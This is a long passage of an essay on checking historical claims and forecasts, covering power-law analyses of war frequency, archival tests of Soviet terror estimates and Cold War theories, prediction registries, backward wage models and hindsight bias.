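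Richardson's formula is a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimated α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With this α, a fraction 10^(−0.53), or about 30 per cent, of the wars that reach any given size above that threshold go on to reach at least ten times that size. Of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths, about 30 per cent reach 100,000, 9 per cent reach a million and 3 per cent reach 10 million.

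Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their real heights. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass a great many tiny ones before meeting a giant, so a long run of tiny people would be poor evidence that the giants had gone.

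For the same reason, average deaths per war is a poor way to compare two periods. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) scaled past death tolls to today's population and looked at conflicts with at least 145,000 dead. The recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, but the tail of the distribution they fitted implied an average of 36.9 million, because it allows for wars worse than any recorded.

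### Replaying two centuries of war

Clauset published his test of the long peace in *Science Advances* in 2018. He used the Correlates of War list of wars between recognised states with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which has 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

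His simulation assumes that nothing changed. It keeps the real starting dates and gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so a minor war of the 1880s might become as deadly as the Second World War. Of the simulated histories, 62 per cent included a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, like the one from 1940 to 2003. Even a cluster like the ten large wars between 1914 and 1939 appeared in 11 per cent.

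Clauset then simulated histories in which new wars kept starting at the old rate after 2003, and compared them with a future in which the peace continued as before, with a large war every 12.8 years. It would take roughly 100 to 140 years for 95 per cent of the simulated histories to have had more large wars than this peaceful future. If the real future had no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less.

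The 62 per cent is the chance of finding a long peace anywhere in the 181 years. The chance that 1940 to 2003 in particular would be so quiet is much smaller, and is the right figure for someone who had singled out those years beforehand. The whole period had 24 large wars, an average of 8.5 per 64 years, but 1940 to 2003 had five. A Poisson process with that average gives five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. At the rate before 1940, the expected number is 10.4 and the chance is 5 per cent, though this treats a rate estimated from 19 wars as if it were exact. The end of the Second World War is an obvious place to look for a change, but Gaddis named the peace only after seeing forty years of it. The evidence for a change is probably stronger than the 62 per cent suggests, but it is still not strong.

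Clauset accepts that a modest change may have occurred, and argues only that a dramatic one would have shown up by now. He also thinks the rules governing war must have changed at some time before the nineteenth century. He told the magazine Nautilus that his model gives a median wait of about 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, and no such war has ever happened.

### Two thousand years, or two hundred

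Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with at least 3,000 dead. Their list includes civil wars and mass killings by dictators such as Stalin. Conflicts with 5 million or more dead came 93 years apart on average, so they considered sixty years without one far too short a period to show a change. By the formula, the chance of going sixty years without one is 52 per cent.

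They also found that large conflicts since 1500 fit a constant rate. This is weak evidence about the long peace, because a test of all 515 years together can easily miss a change confined to the last seventy. The sixty years favour a lasting peace over no change by a factor of up to 1.9. That is little evidence, but it is more than Cirillo allows in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, where he writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

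Braumoeller's 2019 book *Only the Dead* found no long-term decline in how often states start conflicts or in how deadly those conflicts become, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). But a passage of the book in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports that, leaving out the jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller calculated that if the world keeps having 50 wars a century, there is a 13 per cent chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle.

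### When the change might have come

Other researchers estimate the date of a change from the data. Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician, reanalysed Clauset's 95 wars on a University of Oslo blog in 2018. Among the 51 wars above the power-law threshold, he found the clearest break in February 1965, as the Vietnam War escalated. The estimate of α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. At the earlier value, about one in nine of these wars would pass a million battle deaths, compared with about one in a hundred at the later value.

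Hjort reports a 0.7 per cent chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed. But he had searched the whole record for the date that made the difference largest, and the 0.7 per cent does not account for that search. Of his two checks that do look across all dates, one found nothing significant, and the other, which he had tuned to detect this kind of break, gave 6 per cent.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. Hjort told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) again finds 1950 the best estimate, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. It tries to narrow the range by tracking how often certain words appear in books, an idea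 Pinker suggested. This works only if people's language and the deadliness of their wars changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, also detected changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. This supports the optimists' view that something changed around 1950, but if the pattern of war has changed four times in two centuries, it could well change again.

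### Which wars to count

Michael Spagat, Brennen Fagan and Stijn van Weezel think the Correlates of War list is biased. Before 1920, a war counts as interstate only if Britain or France recognised both sides, so the list has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. They used a newer database, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and includes those against unrecognised opponents.

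The table compares the number of wars after 1950 with the number expected at the earlier rate.

| Soldiers killed in battle | Wars, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 (all wars) | 203 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 | 98 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Conventional wars have clearly become rarer. If their rate had not changed, the chance of seeing only 49 would be less than 1 in 10,000. For the deadlier half, those with more than 4,178 killed, the chance of seeing so few is about 3 per cent. There were four wars with more than 100,000 killed, exactly as many as the earlier rate implies, but a test on so few could easily miss a real decline. Spagat and his colleagues calculate that even for the deadlier half, their method would miss a 30 per cent drop more often than not.

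The evidence for a decline gets stronger when researchers divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no decline in the raw numbers but, according to Spagat and colleagues, puts the probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947 at 66 per cent or more. Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and his colleagues compare deaths per person to a murder rate. India has far more murders than El Salvador, but an Indian is much less likely to be murdered. Both points are right, because deaths per person measure the average person's danger, while raw totals are the better guide to whether states have stopped fighting enormous wars.

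### Seventeen years without a war between states

Clauset's data stop at 2003, just before a much more unusual lull. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a July 2020 review of Braumoeller's book, Reiter (2020) noted that no war between states had begun since 2003, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. By his count, the world had not gone seventeen years without a new war between states since before Napoleon.

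In Clauset's record a new war between states begins every 1.91 years on average, so the chance that a given gap lasts at least seventeen years is e^(−17/1.91), or about 1 in 7,000. The chance that any of the hundred or so gaps in the record would be that long is still only about 1.4 per cent. Clauset's list has one gap of eighteen years, but it also misses many early wars. In the summer of 2020, a researcher could have rejected the hypothesis that the rate had not changed, at the usual standard of evidence, without waiting another century.

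In September 2020, Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war, and in February 2022 Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The rate may really have been lower for those seventeen years, but a test of past data cannot show that a lower rate will last.

Uppsala University counted two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. The eight included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. The program counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so some of the eight were much smaller than the wars on Clauset's list. One country can also add several conflicts to the total. Israel, for example, was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran, and against the Houthis in Yemen, according to the broadcaster DW. Still, 13 of the 65 conflicts involving states killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since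 1992. Organised violence of every kind killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

None of the eight conflicts was between two great powers, so the long peace that Gaddis described has continued. It has also continued by Clauset's measure. The war in Ukraine is large, with 94,700 deaths in 2025 alone, but Clauset's peaceful pattern allows for a large war about every thirteen years.

Spagat and his colleagues proposed a test of their own claim. If fewer than four wars in the deadliest quarter of their database's range begin between 2012 and 2031, their method will show a significant decline even for wars of that size. They noted that the war in Ukraine almost surely counted as one. The wars in Yemen, Sudan and Ethiopia's Tigray region may well bring the total to four, if Project Mars classes them as conventional.

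### What mechanisms can add

People who expect the peace to last usually cite nuclear weapons, trade, alliances, democracy, international institutions and a growing belief that war is foolish, in addition to the number of wars. If these explanations are sound, they can support a forecast long before enough quiet years have passed to support one.

The table below shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. The theory is that great-power wars have started on average once every four centuries since 1945, assuming they started once a century before then. The first column shows how strongly someone believes the theory on other grounds, and the second shows how strongly they should believe it after taking the 81 quiet years into account.

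| Belief that the rate fell, from other evidence | Belief after counting 81 quiet years | Chance of a great-power war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 65% | 21% |
| 80% | 88% | 15% |

The quiet years make every forecast slightly more optimistic. Most of the difference between the forecasts comes from the first column, so a forecast is only as good as the evidence about mechanisms.

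That evidence can come from many more cases than the series of big wars. A researcher can compare thousands of pairs of countries, year by year, and check whether those that trade more fight less. Such studies mostly measure military disputes, which are common, and a link between trade and disputes may not extend to war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* applied Chen's statistical model of disputes to wars and got null results. Wars are so rare that the test may have been too weak to find an effect, but a forecaster cannot assume that one exists.

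Nuclear deterrence has no such set of cases. Much of the evidence for it is that the superpowers did not fight, and anyone who relies on that evidence cannot then cite deterrence as a separate reason to expect the peace to last. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in 2025 without going to all-out war. Braumoeller cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when one person's decision aboard a Soviet submarine kept it from using a nuclear weapon. Deterrence could also make wars rarer but deadlier. If it halved the number of great-power wars and made each ten times as deadly, expected deaths would rise fivefold.

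The idea that the superpowers learned to limit their wars has better independent evidence. Spagat and his colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that American planners had hardly considered limited war before Korea. After that war, both sides had an example of how to stop short of a world war. Jervis relied on what officials wrote and said, not on counts of battle deaths. But Spagat and his colleagues looked for historical reasons after the statistics had pointed to 1950, so the match in dates is partly an accommodation.

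Some mechanisms make war more likely. Clauset lists alliances breaking up, democracies becoming autocracies, and nationalism, which globalisation may provoke. He suggests peace in Europe may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so that the world's total stayed about the same. Braumoeller thinks international orders, such as the Western one since 1945, keep the peace among their members but make war with outsiders more likely. The invasion of Ukraine fits that idea, since Ukraine was not a member of NATO, though he had not said where or when such a war would come. He also thought the Western order was fraying.

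Reiter was more hopeful that trade, democracy and international organisations would keep preventing wars, "if the liberal order endures (certainly, a big if)". That condition makes his claim a projection rather than a forecast, which would also require predicting whether the order will endure.

Even so, stating the conditions has a practical advantage, because people can check alliances, trade and the number of democracies every year, as they could check growth rates against the 1960 population formula. Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten the wait of a century or more. Claims about deterrence are also claims about what leaders feared and intended in particular crises, so researchers can find evidence against them in documents without waiting for another war.

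## Guesses about the Soviet Union checked against archives opened later

The Soviet Union is a good case for checking claims against documents, because its government hid its records for decades and then collapsed. Until then, Western scholars who wanted to know how many people Stalin had imprisoned or shot worked from census totals, voter rolls, economic plans and the memories of survivors. Their estimates differed by millions. In the early 1990s historians gained access to the camp administration's files and could compare the old estimates with the state's counts.

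Historians can test even a claim about a single event against archives opened later, if the claim implies something about documents that the person making it has not seen.

### Counting Stalin's prisoners

In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police arrested and shot huge numbers of people. Most who survived arrest went to the Gulag, a network of labour camps. Robert Conquest, a British historian whose book *The Great Terror* gave the period its name, published some of the best-known high estimates of the number of victims. The economic historian Stephen Wheatcroft argued for lower ones. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) reports that scholars on both sides complained about the lack of archives and said that archives would prove them right.

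The table compares the figures in Conquest's revised edition of 1990 with those that Getty and his co-authors found in police and camp records.

| Quantity | Conquest | Archives | Conquest ÷ archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | about 2.5 million | 3 |
| People in camps, 1938 | 7 million | 1.9 million | 3.7 |
| People in camps, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million | 4.8 |
| Deaths in camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 | 12 |
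| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 | 1.5 |

Conquest's estimate of executions was fairly close, but his estimate of deaths in the camps was far too high because two smaller errors multiplied. He had 3.7 times too many prisoners, and his figures imply that 29 per cent of them died over the two years, whereas the archival figures imply about 8 per cent.

The best published guess about executions came from Roy Medvedev, a dissident Soviet historian, who put them at 500,000 to 600,000. Olga Shatunovskaia, who had investigated the purges as a party official under Khrushchev, put them at 7 million, ten times too many. In 1979 the American political scientist Jerry Hough guessed too low, thinking that deaths in the purge were probably in the low hundreds of thousands. Rummel's *Lethal Politics* (1990) gave 4,345,000 victims for 1936 to 1938, about five times the total of executions and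 camp deaths in the table. Rummel may have included kinds of death not in the table, but the evidence available in 1990 could not have justified a figure to the nearest thousand.

The most accurate guess at the number of Soviet prisoners was one of the oldest. In 1948 the sociologist Nicholas Timasheff compared the number of people entitled to vote in the election of December 1937 with the number of adults. Because prisoners could not vote, he inferred that there were about 2.3 million of them, roughly a fifth more than the archives show. The economist Naum Jasny used a captured copy of the 1941 economic plan to see how much work the police expected from their prisoners, and estimated that there were up to 3.5 million, when about 1.9 million were in camps and colonies. In 1981 Wheatcroft argued from population data that there could have been at most 4 to 5 million in 1939, which was correct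 as an upper limit but still twice the true figure.

These three men worked from numbers the state had produced for other purposes, such as running an election. According to Getty and his co-authors, the much higher totals seem to have come from guesses, rumours and extrapolation from what people had seen in particular places. Timasheff's success alone is weak evidence for his method, because published estimates ran from about 2 million to 15 million and one of them was likely to fall near the truth. Better evidence is that Jasny, who also used official figures, came closer than scholars who relied on survivors.

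### How complete the records are

The camp records have gaps and errors. No single agency kept a full list of victims, and Getty's team could read only some of the more than 3,000 files in the main collection. Camp commandants had reason to overcount prisoners to get a bigger budget, or to undercount them to get an easier production target. A 1939 report lists almost twice as many escapes for 1938 as a table officials compiled ten years later.

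Officials used the archived prisoner counts to run the camps, and finance officials, economic planners and the census-takers of 1937 and 1939 worked with totals of about the same size. To hide several million prisoners, the police would have had to deceive the offices that paid for the camps.

Much of the later dispute was about what to count. Rosefielde (1997) used population data to argue that Stalin killed at least 5.2 million people between 1927 and 1938, and probably about 10 million. He presented this as refuting Getty and his co-authors, who had written that deaths were unlikely to reach 2 million in the 1930s. But their limit covered executions and deaths in custody or exile, not starvation in the famine of 1932–33, which Rosefielde's total included, so both figures could be roughly right.

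Ellman (2002) points out that scholars also confused the number of prisoners at one time with the number who passed through. The camps released 5.4 million people between 1934 and 1952, far more than most readers had expected. A fifth to two-fifths of inmates left every year and others replaced them, so a former prisoner could have met a great many people without the camps ever holding that many at once. Ellman put all deaths from repression in 1937–38 at between 950,000 and 1.2 million. This is more than the recorded executions and camp deaths, but about a third of Conquest's total for those two categories.

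Arrest totals can also mislead because they may count the same person more than once. Gulag.online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* warns that the police reports count cases, and that in the first two decades of Soviet rule the police arrested some members of the old political parties four or five times. It estimates about 5.1 to 5.3 million victims of political terror over the whole Soviet period.

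The most serious gap was that counts of camp inmates left out people the police had already killed. In 1939 Russians made up 63 per cent of camp inmates and 58 per cent of the population, and Getty and his co-authors concluded that the terror had not fallen especially hard on other nationalities. They noted, however, that Poles and Germans had suffered badly, and that nobody yet had figures on the nationality of the people shot. Later work in the secret-police files found that operations aimed at Poles, Germans, Latvians and other national groups accounted for about 247,000 of the executions, more than a third.

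### Why the Soviet Union gave up the Cold War

Archives can also test explanations, though less decisively. In "Power Test" (*Security Studies*, 2000), the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth argued that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat from the Cold War in the late 1980s. They included specific predictions about what newly opened archives would show. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites the article as a model for other scholars.

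Schweller and Wohlforth are realists, meaning they explain what states do mainly by their relative power. Wohlforth (2000) argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* that a declining power can attack before it gets weaker, hold on to what it has, or make concessions abroad while it repairs its economy. The Soviet Union was clearly weaker than the United States, so attacking made no sense, especially in a world with nuclear weapons. It could not hope to split the Western alliance. Using force to keep its own allies would have united its opponents and done more harm than the allies were worth. Concessions were therefore the most likely choice, though not the only possible one.

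This argument implies several things about the documents, and Wohlforth described the evidence already available on each.

| If economic decline drove the retreat | Evidence that Wohlforth cited in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Leaders should have justified concessions by the cost of competing | In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo, the ruling committee, that "we are already at the limit of our capabilities" |
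| Conservatives should have seen the decline too | Conservative ministers and many people in the army and the arms industry agreed that the country could not bear the costs for long |
| Opponents of the retreat should have lacked a workable alternative | Critics argued mostly about its timing, terms and tactics |
| The economy should have been in real trouble | The budget deficit appeared in 1985, earlier than outsiders knew, and East Germany was almost bankrupt by November 1989 |
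| Earlier leaders should also have been reluctant to use force | The Soviet army did not invade Poland in 1980–81, when the trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule |

Wohlforth already had all of this evidence, so it supports the theory only as an accommodation. Realists had not forecast the end of the Cold War, and Wohlforth accepted that their theories do little to predict timing.

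The main rival explanation gives more weight to ideas and to Gorbachev himself. Wohlforth was replying to a 1999 article of the same title by Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War. Kramer pointed out that Politburo records from as early as 1980 are full of worry about Soviet decline, yet none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered his reforms. If leaders who saw the same decline behaved differently, something else must explain the difference. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English criticised Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks for neglecting the "new thinkers", the reformers who favoured a different relationship with the West.

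Wohlforth answered that governments try familiar remedies first. Gorbachev, too, first tried to speed up the existing economy, and retreated deeply abroad only when that failed. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) added that the retreat had begun earlier than in most accounts.

A document helps to decide between two theories only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remark like Gorbachev's had a 90 per cent chance of turning up if economic decline drove policy, and a 75 per cent chance if new ideas did, since a reformer with other motives would still use economic arguments to persuade colleagues. The remark then favours the economic theory by a factor of only 1.2.

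The records on Poland provide a better test. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, argues that much of the dispute depends on whether the leaders before Gorbachev would have sent troops if nothing else could have kept the Polish Communists in power. Kramer thinks they would have, because Yuri Andropov, then head of the secret police, cared only about holding the Communist bloc together. But on 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He mentioned the economic sanctions that an invasion would bring. The foreign minister and the party's chief ideologist also ruled out troops, and nobody objected.

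If such a remark had a 50 per cent chance under the economic theory and a 10 per cent chance under Kramer's view of Andropov, it favours the economic theory by a factor of five. Kramer treated the remark as an anomaly. Some caution is reasonable because the Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so the Politburo never had to choose between invading and losing Poland.

Trachtenberg thinks Wohlforth may not have gone far enough. Soviet leaders had known about the economic problem since the late 1960s, so if decline produces moderation, Soviet policy should have been fairly moderate throughout the 1970s. Historians can check this new retrodiction against the records of that decade. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 is an obvious difficulty for it.

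None of this tests the predictions made in 2000. The Polish transcript was in print by 1995, so it was not unseen evidence. Wohlforth (2011), in *No one loves a realist explanation*, reviewed the argument against newer evidence and found that it had held up, but he was judging his own work, as Turchin did with his forecasts of unrest. Gill and his co-authors praise the predictions without checking them. Some historians, such as Vladislav Zubok in *Collapse* (2021), blame much of the final economic crisis on Gorbachev's own reforms. If they are right, the decline of the last Soviet years was partly a result of his choices and cannot fully explain them.

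Kramer doubted that even completely open archives would vindicate either side. He is probably right about the general dispute over power and ideas, because both could have moved Gorbachev. Archives are better at testing narrower claims. The claim that the Politburo would have invaded to save Polish communism concerns what about a dozen men were prepared to do in one month, and the minutes of their meetings can count heavily against it. Wohlforth had complained in *Reality Check* that scholars of international politics rarely spell out what their theories imply about evidence.

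### A programme for testing historians

Gill and his co-authors want historians to routinely check their guesses against archives opened later. The group includes the historian Marc Trachtenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s collected nearly 30,000 forecasts from experts. The group argues that historians already fill gaps in the record with guesses, usually without saying so. One historian, for example, concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States stopped being an issue in 1940. Documents later found in British and American archives showed that the unpaid debts strained relations for decades.

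They propose four ways of making such guesses testable.

- **Predictions in articles.** Authors add a paragraph or an online appendix saying what unseen documents should show, how confident they are and why. This is cheap, but someone else has to do the checking later.
- **Registration.** Historians publish their predictions after the early research and before they visit the archive or interview witnesses.
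- **Scoring old claims.** Researchers look for guesses in published books and check them against evidence that has come out since. Anyone can do this, though old claims are often vague and rarely state a level of confidence.
- **Retrodiction tournaments.** Organisers collect newly released documents, give historians the background, and ask them to predict the contents. Because everybody answers the same questions, the organisers can compare people and methods.

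Registration is a weaker safeguard in history than in most laboratory science, because the evidence already exists and a historian can read the files before registering a "prediction" about them. Closed archives solve this problem. The British National Archives keeps many government papers closed for twenty years, but its catalogue often shows which files exist, so historians could publish guesses about a file that nobody outside government can open.

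Of the four, only tournaments are likely to produce enough answers to measure skill. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and guessing is right half the time. A guesser will get at least seven out of ten right 17 per cent of the time, so that score is weak evidence of skill. The chance of guessing at least 70 out of 100 correctly is about 1 in 25,000. Gill and his co-authors describe how to run a tournament but report no results from one. They would also let non-experts take part, which would provide a baseline, since historians who do no better than attentive amateurs with the same background notes have not shown special skill.

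Gill and his co-authors expect some historians to object that history is unpredictable and that lessons from one case do not apply to another. They reply that nobody knows how far this is true, that testing is the way to find out, and that some people do forecast better than others. The Soviet estimates support them a little, because Timasheff and Medvedev were roughly right about the size of things that the government was hiding.

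Other historians will say that they already revise their work, as C. V. Wedgwood did when she rewrote her 1935 biography of the Earl of Strafford after new evidence appeared. The reply, which seems the strongest of the three, is that such revisions are rare and selective, and that authors seldom explain where their reasoning went wrong. Both sides in the Gulag dispute had promised that archives would prove them right, yet when the archives opened, scholars went on arguing about whether a total should include famine deaths. Gill and his co-authors suggest that opponents agree in advance which findings would count. Conquest and Wheatcroft could have agreed on definitions in the 1980s, before either knew which would help his case.

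The last objection is that historians will not want to be wrong in public. Gill and his co-authors answer that historians already correct one another all the time, and that the profession should not punish honest mistakes. That is good advice, but historians would still have an incentive to stay vague.

### Registering forecasts from theories

Andrew Miller, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, examined predictions in leading international relations journals and found this vagueness to be widespread. Miller told the Center for Open Science that only about 1 per cent of the articles with a prediction contained one that events could prove false. The predicted events were eight years away on average, and in one case 78 years away.

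In "Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science", Miller proposes that scholars put such predictions in a public registry, and the Center now offers a template for doing so. Scholars must specify the theory, the variables, the outcome and how to measure it, the period in which it should happen, and the conditions under which the theory applies. The registry records every change. In ordinary registration, researchers register a plan, collect the data and then publish the result, but under Miller's scheme a journal publishes the article before the outcome is known, with a link to the registered prediction so that readers can check it years later.

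Turchin would have had to add a measure of unrest to his letter to *Nature* before registering it. A registry would also have kept his 2017 threshold for deaths visible when he declared that forecast correct.

Miller calls registration a "win-win", because a wrong prediction shows how to improve the theory. This holds only if the author accepts that the prediction failed. Authors can still add an exception afterwards, but a registry lets readers see that the exception is new. Miller also cites a study in which the US government's assessments of which countries would seek nuclear weapons became correct in 80 per cent of cases. Most countries never try to build a bomb, so that figure needs comparing with the score of someone who always answers "no".

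### Predicting wages that nobody has seen

Economic historians face a version of this problem in which they can test thousands of retrodictions at once. *Predictive Modeling the Past* (Paker, Stephenson and Wallis, 2025) studies English wages from 1200 to 1900. The largest collection has 9,591 records of labourers' daily wages, spread very unevenly, with more than 900 for the 1890s and three for the 1240s. The usual method fits a single equation to all the centuries, and it can overfit the few payments recorded in sparse periods.

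Paker and her co-authors work backwards instead.

1. They train a model on the later years, for which there are plenty of records.
2. They use it to predict wages in the years just before those.
3. They compare the predictions with the surviving records for those earlier years, which the model has not yet used.
4. They add these records to the training data and move back again.

They prefer models that do well at the third step. Most of the gain comes from building a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the ones before it.

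Their predictions of unseen wages were over 26 per cent more accurate than those of a linear equation tested in the same way. Their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would change with a different sample of records, were on average 60 per cent smaller than with the usual method. *Predictive modeling the past* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put that reduction at 72 per cent for a slightly shorter period. The accuracy figure is the better evidence, because an estimate with small standard errors can still be wrong.

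The new series sometimes differs from the Bank of England's by more than 10 per cent. It suggests that after the Black Death of 1348, unskilled wages rose faster and further than skilled ones, making workers' incomes more equal. The largest difference from the Bank's figures, 23 per cent, is for craftsmen in the 1330s. That decade is hard to estimate with this method because a model moving backwards is trained mostly on wages from after the plague, when labour was scarce, and has to estimate wages for a time when the country was crowded.

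The authors can also check predictions only against surviving records, a limit that more computing cannot remove. If the employers whose accounts survive paid unusual wages, every method will reproduce the bias. The paper fills gaps in the record very well, but it does not test a theory of why wages changed, so it is closer to Timasheff's work than to Wohlforth's.

### From guessing the past to forecasting

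No study that Gill and his co-authors cite compares the same people on both retrodictions and forecasts, so it is unclear whether skill at one carries over to the other. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, experts who explained everything by one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas did slightly better. Social scientists who forecast changes in depression, prejudice and political polarisation during the first year of the pandemic were no more accurate than a sample of ordinary Americans. Good forecasters tend to think in probabilities, use simple models and revise their views. Gill and his co-authors hope that these habits also help with retrodiction, but they say nobody has found out whether they do.

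Medvedev's estimate of Soviet executions was the closest of those compared here, but his estimate of arrests was two to three times too high. Conquest's estimates were off by factors ranging from 1.5 to 12. If accuracy on one quantity did not carry over to another from the same two years, it may not carry over to another country or century.

People who guess about the past also have an advantage over forecasters. Someone guessing what the Politburo said in 1986 already knows that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, which rules out many possibilities. Good scores on retrodictions will therefore probably overstate how well the same person would forecast.

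A theory can explain past events well and still predict future ones poorly. Russia in 2022 was much weaker than the West, as the Soviet Union had been in the 1980s, so anyone applying Wohlforth's reasoning would have thought an invasion of Ukraine unlikely. Vladimir Putin invaded anyway and brought on the kind of sanctions that Andropov had wanted to avoid. This one case does not refute Wohlforth, who was writing about a superpower in a two-sided contest and made only probabilistic claims.

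A direct test would ask the same people about documents they have not seen and about events in the next few years, then check whether those who do well on one set of questions also do well on the other. Questions about the past are harder to write because historians know how most important events turned out, and hindsight bias makes it hard for them to set that knowledge aside. The organisers therefore need either very obscure questions or forecasters who do not know the answers.

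## Past questions put to forecasters who do not know the answer

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias experimentally in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Researchers have since tried to avoid this bias by choosing questions whose answers few people remember, and by questioning language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text.

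### What knowing the outcome does to a judgment

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only this passage. The other four also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of them got a false report. He asked all the students to judge from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

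| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Baruch Fischhoff ran six experiments in which some students were told how an event had ended and others were not. The events were the war between the British and the Gurkhas, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the therapy of two patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were not told, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Being told the outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who thought the British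 had won rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.8, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

A higher estimate isn't always a mistake, because a result can teach the reader something about how such wars go. So in another experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points on average. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who had not heard the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. Among students trying to ignore the outcome, however, those told of the British victory in Nepal gave it almost the same probability as students told nothing.

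FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three replications of hindsight bias experiments and counts two as failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment closest to a historian's task, in which people try to ignore what they know. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in any particular case is hard to know.

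Fischhoff also mentions, in a footnote, five experiments in which people's estimates did not depend on whether the possible outcomes lay in the past or the future. People who do not know the answer seem to treat past and future events in much the same way.

### Pastcasting

Pastcasting relies on forecasters not knowing the answers to questions about the past. An organiser picks a question that events have already settled but few people remember, such as whether a provincial government fell in a certain spring. The forecaster reads only sources from before a chosen date, gives a probability and learns the answer at once, whereas feedback on an ordinary forecast might take months. Anyone who recognises the event skips the question.

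The essay *Retrospective forecasting* argues for applying the method to famous events as well. Its main example is the chance of a Confederate victory in the American Civil War, as it stood just before the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. The forecaster may use only facts available in June 1863, but can combine them with the best present-day understanding of how wars go. The argument for doing this rests on Bayes' theorem:

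> P(theory | event) = P(event | theory) × P(theory) / P(event)

As with the Politburo documents, how strongly an event supports a theory depends on how likely the event was under each theory. The Soviet collapse, for instance, supports economists who distrust central planning only if their theory would have made a collapse likely beforehand. The essay also argues that we can't judge people in the past without knowing the odds they faced. Lincoln may have been a skilful politician who was bound to win the war, or a reckless one who risked the Union on even odds.

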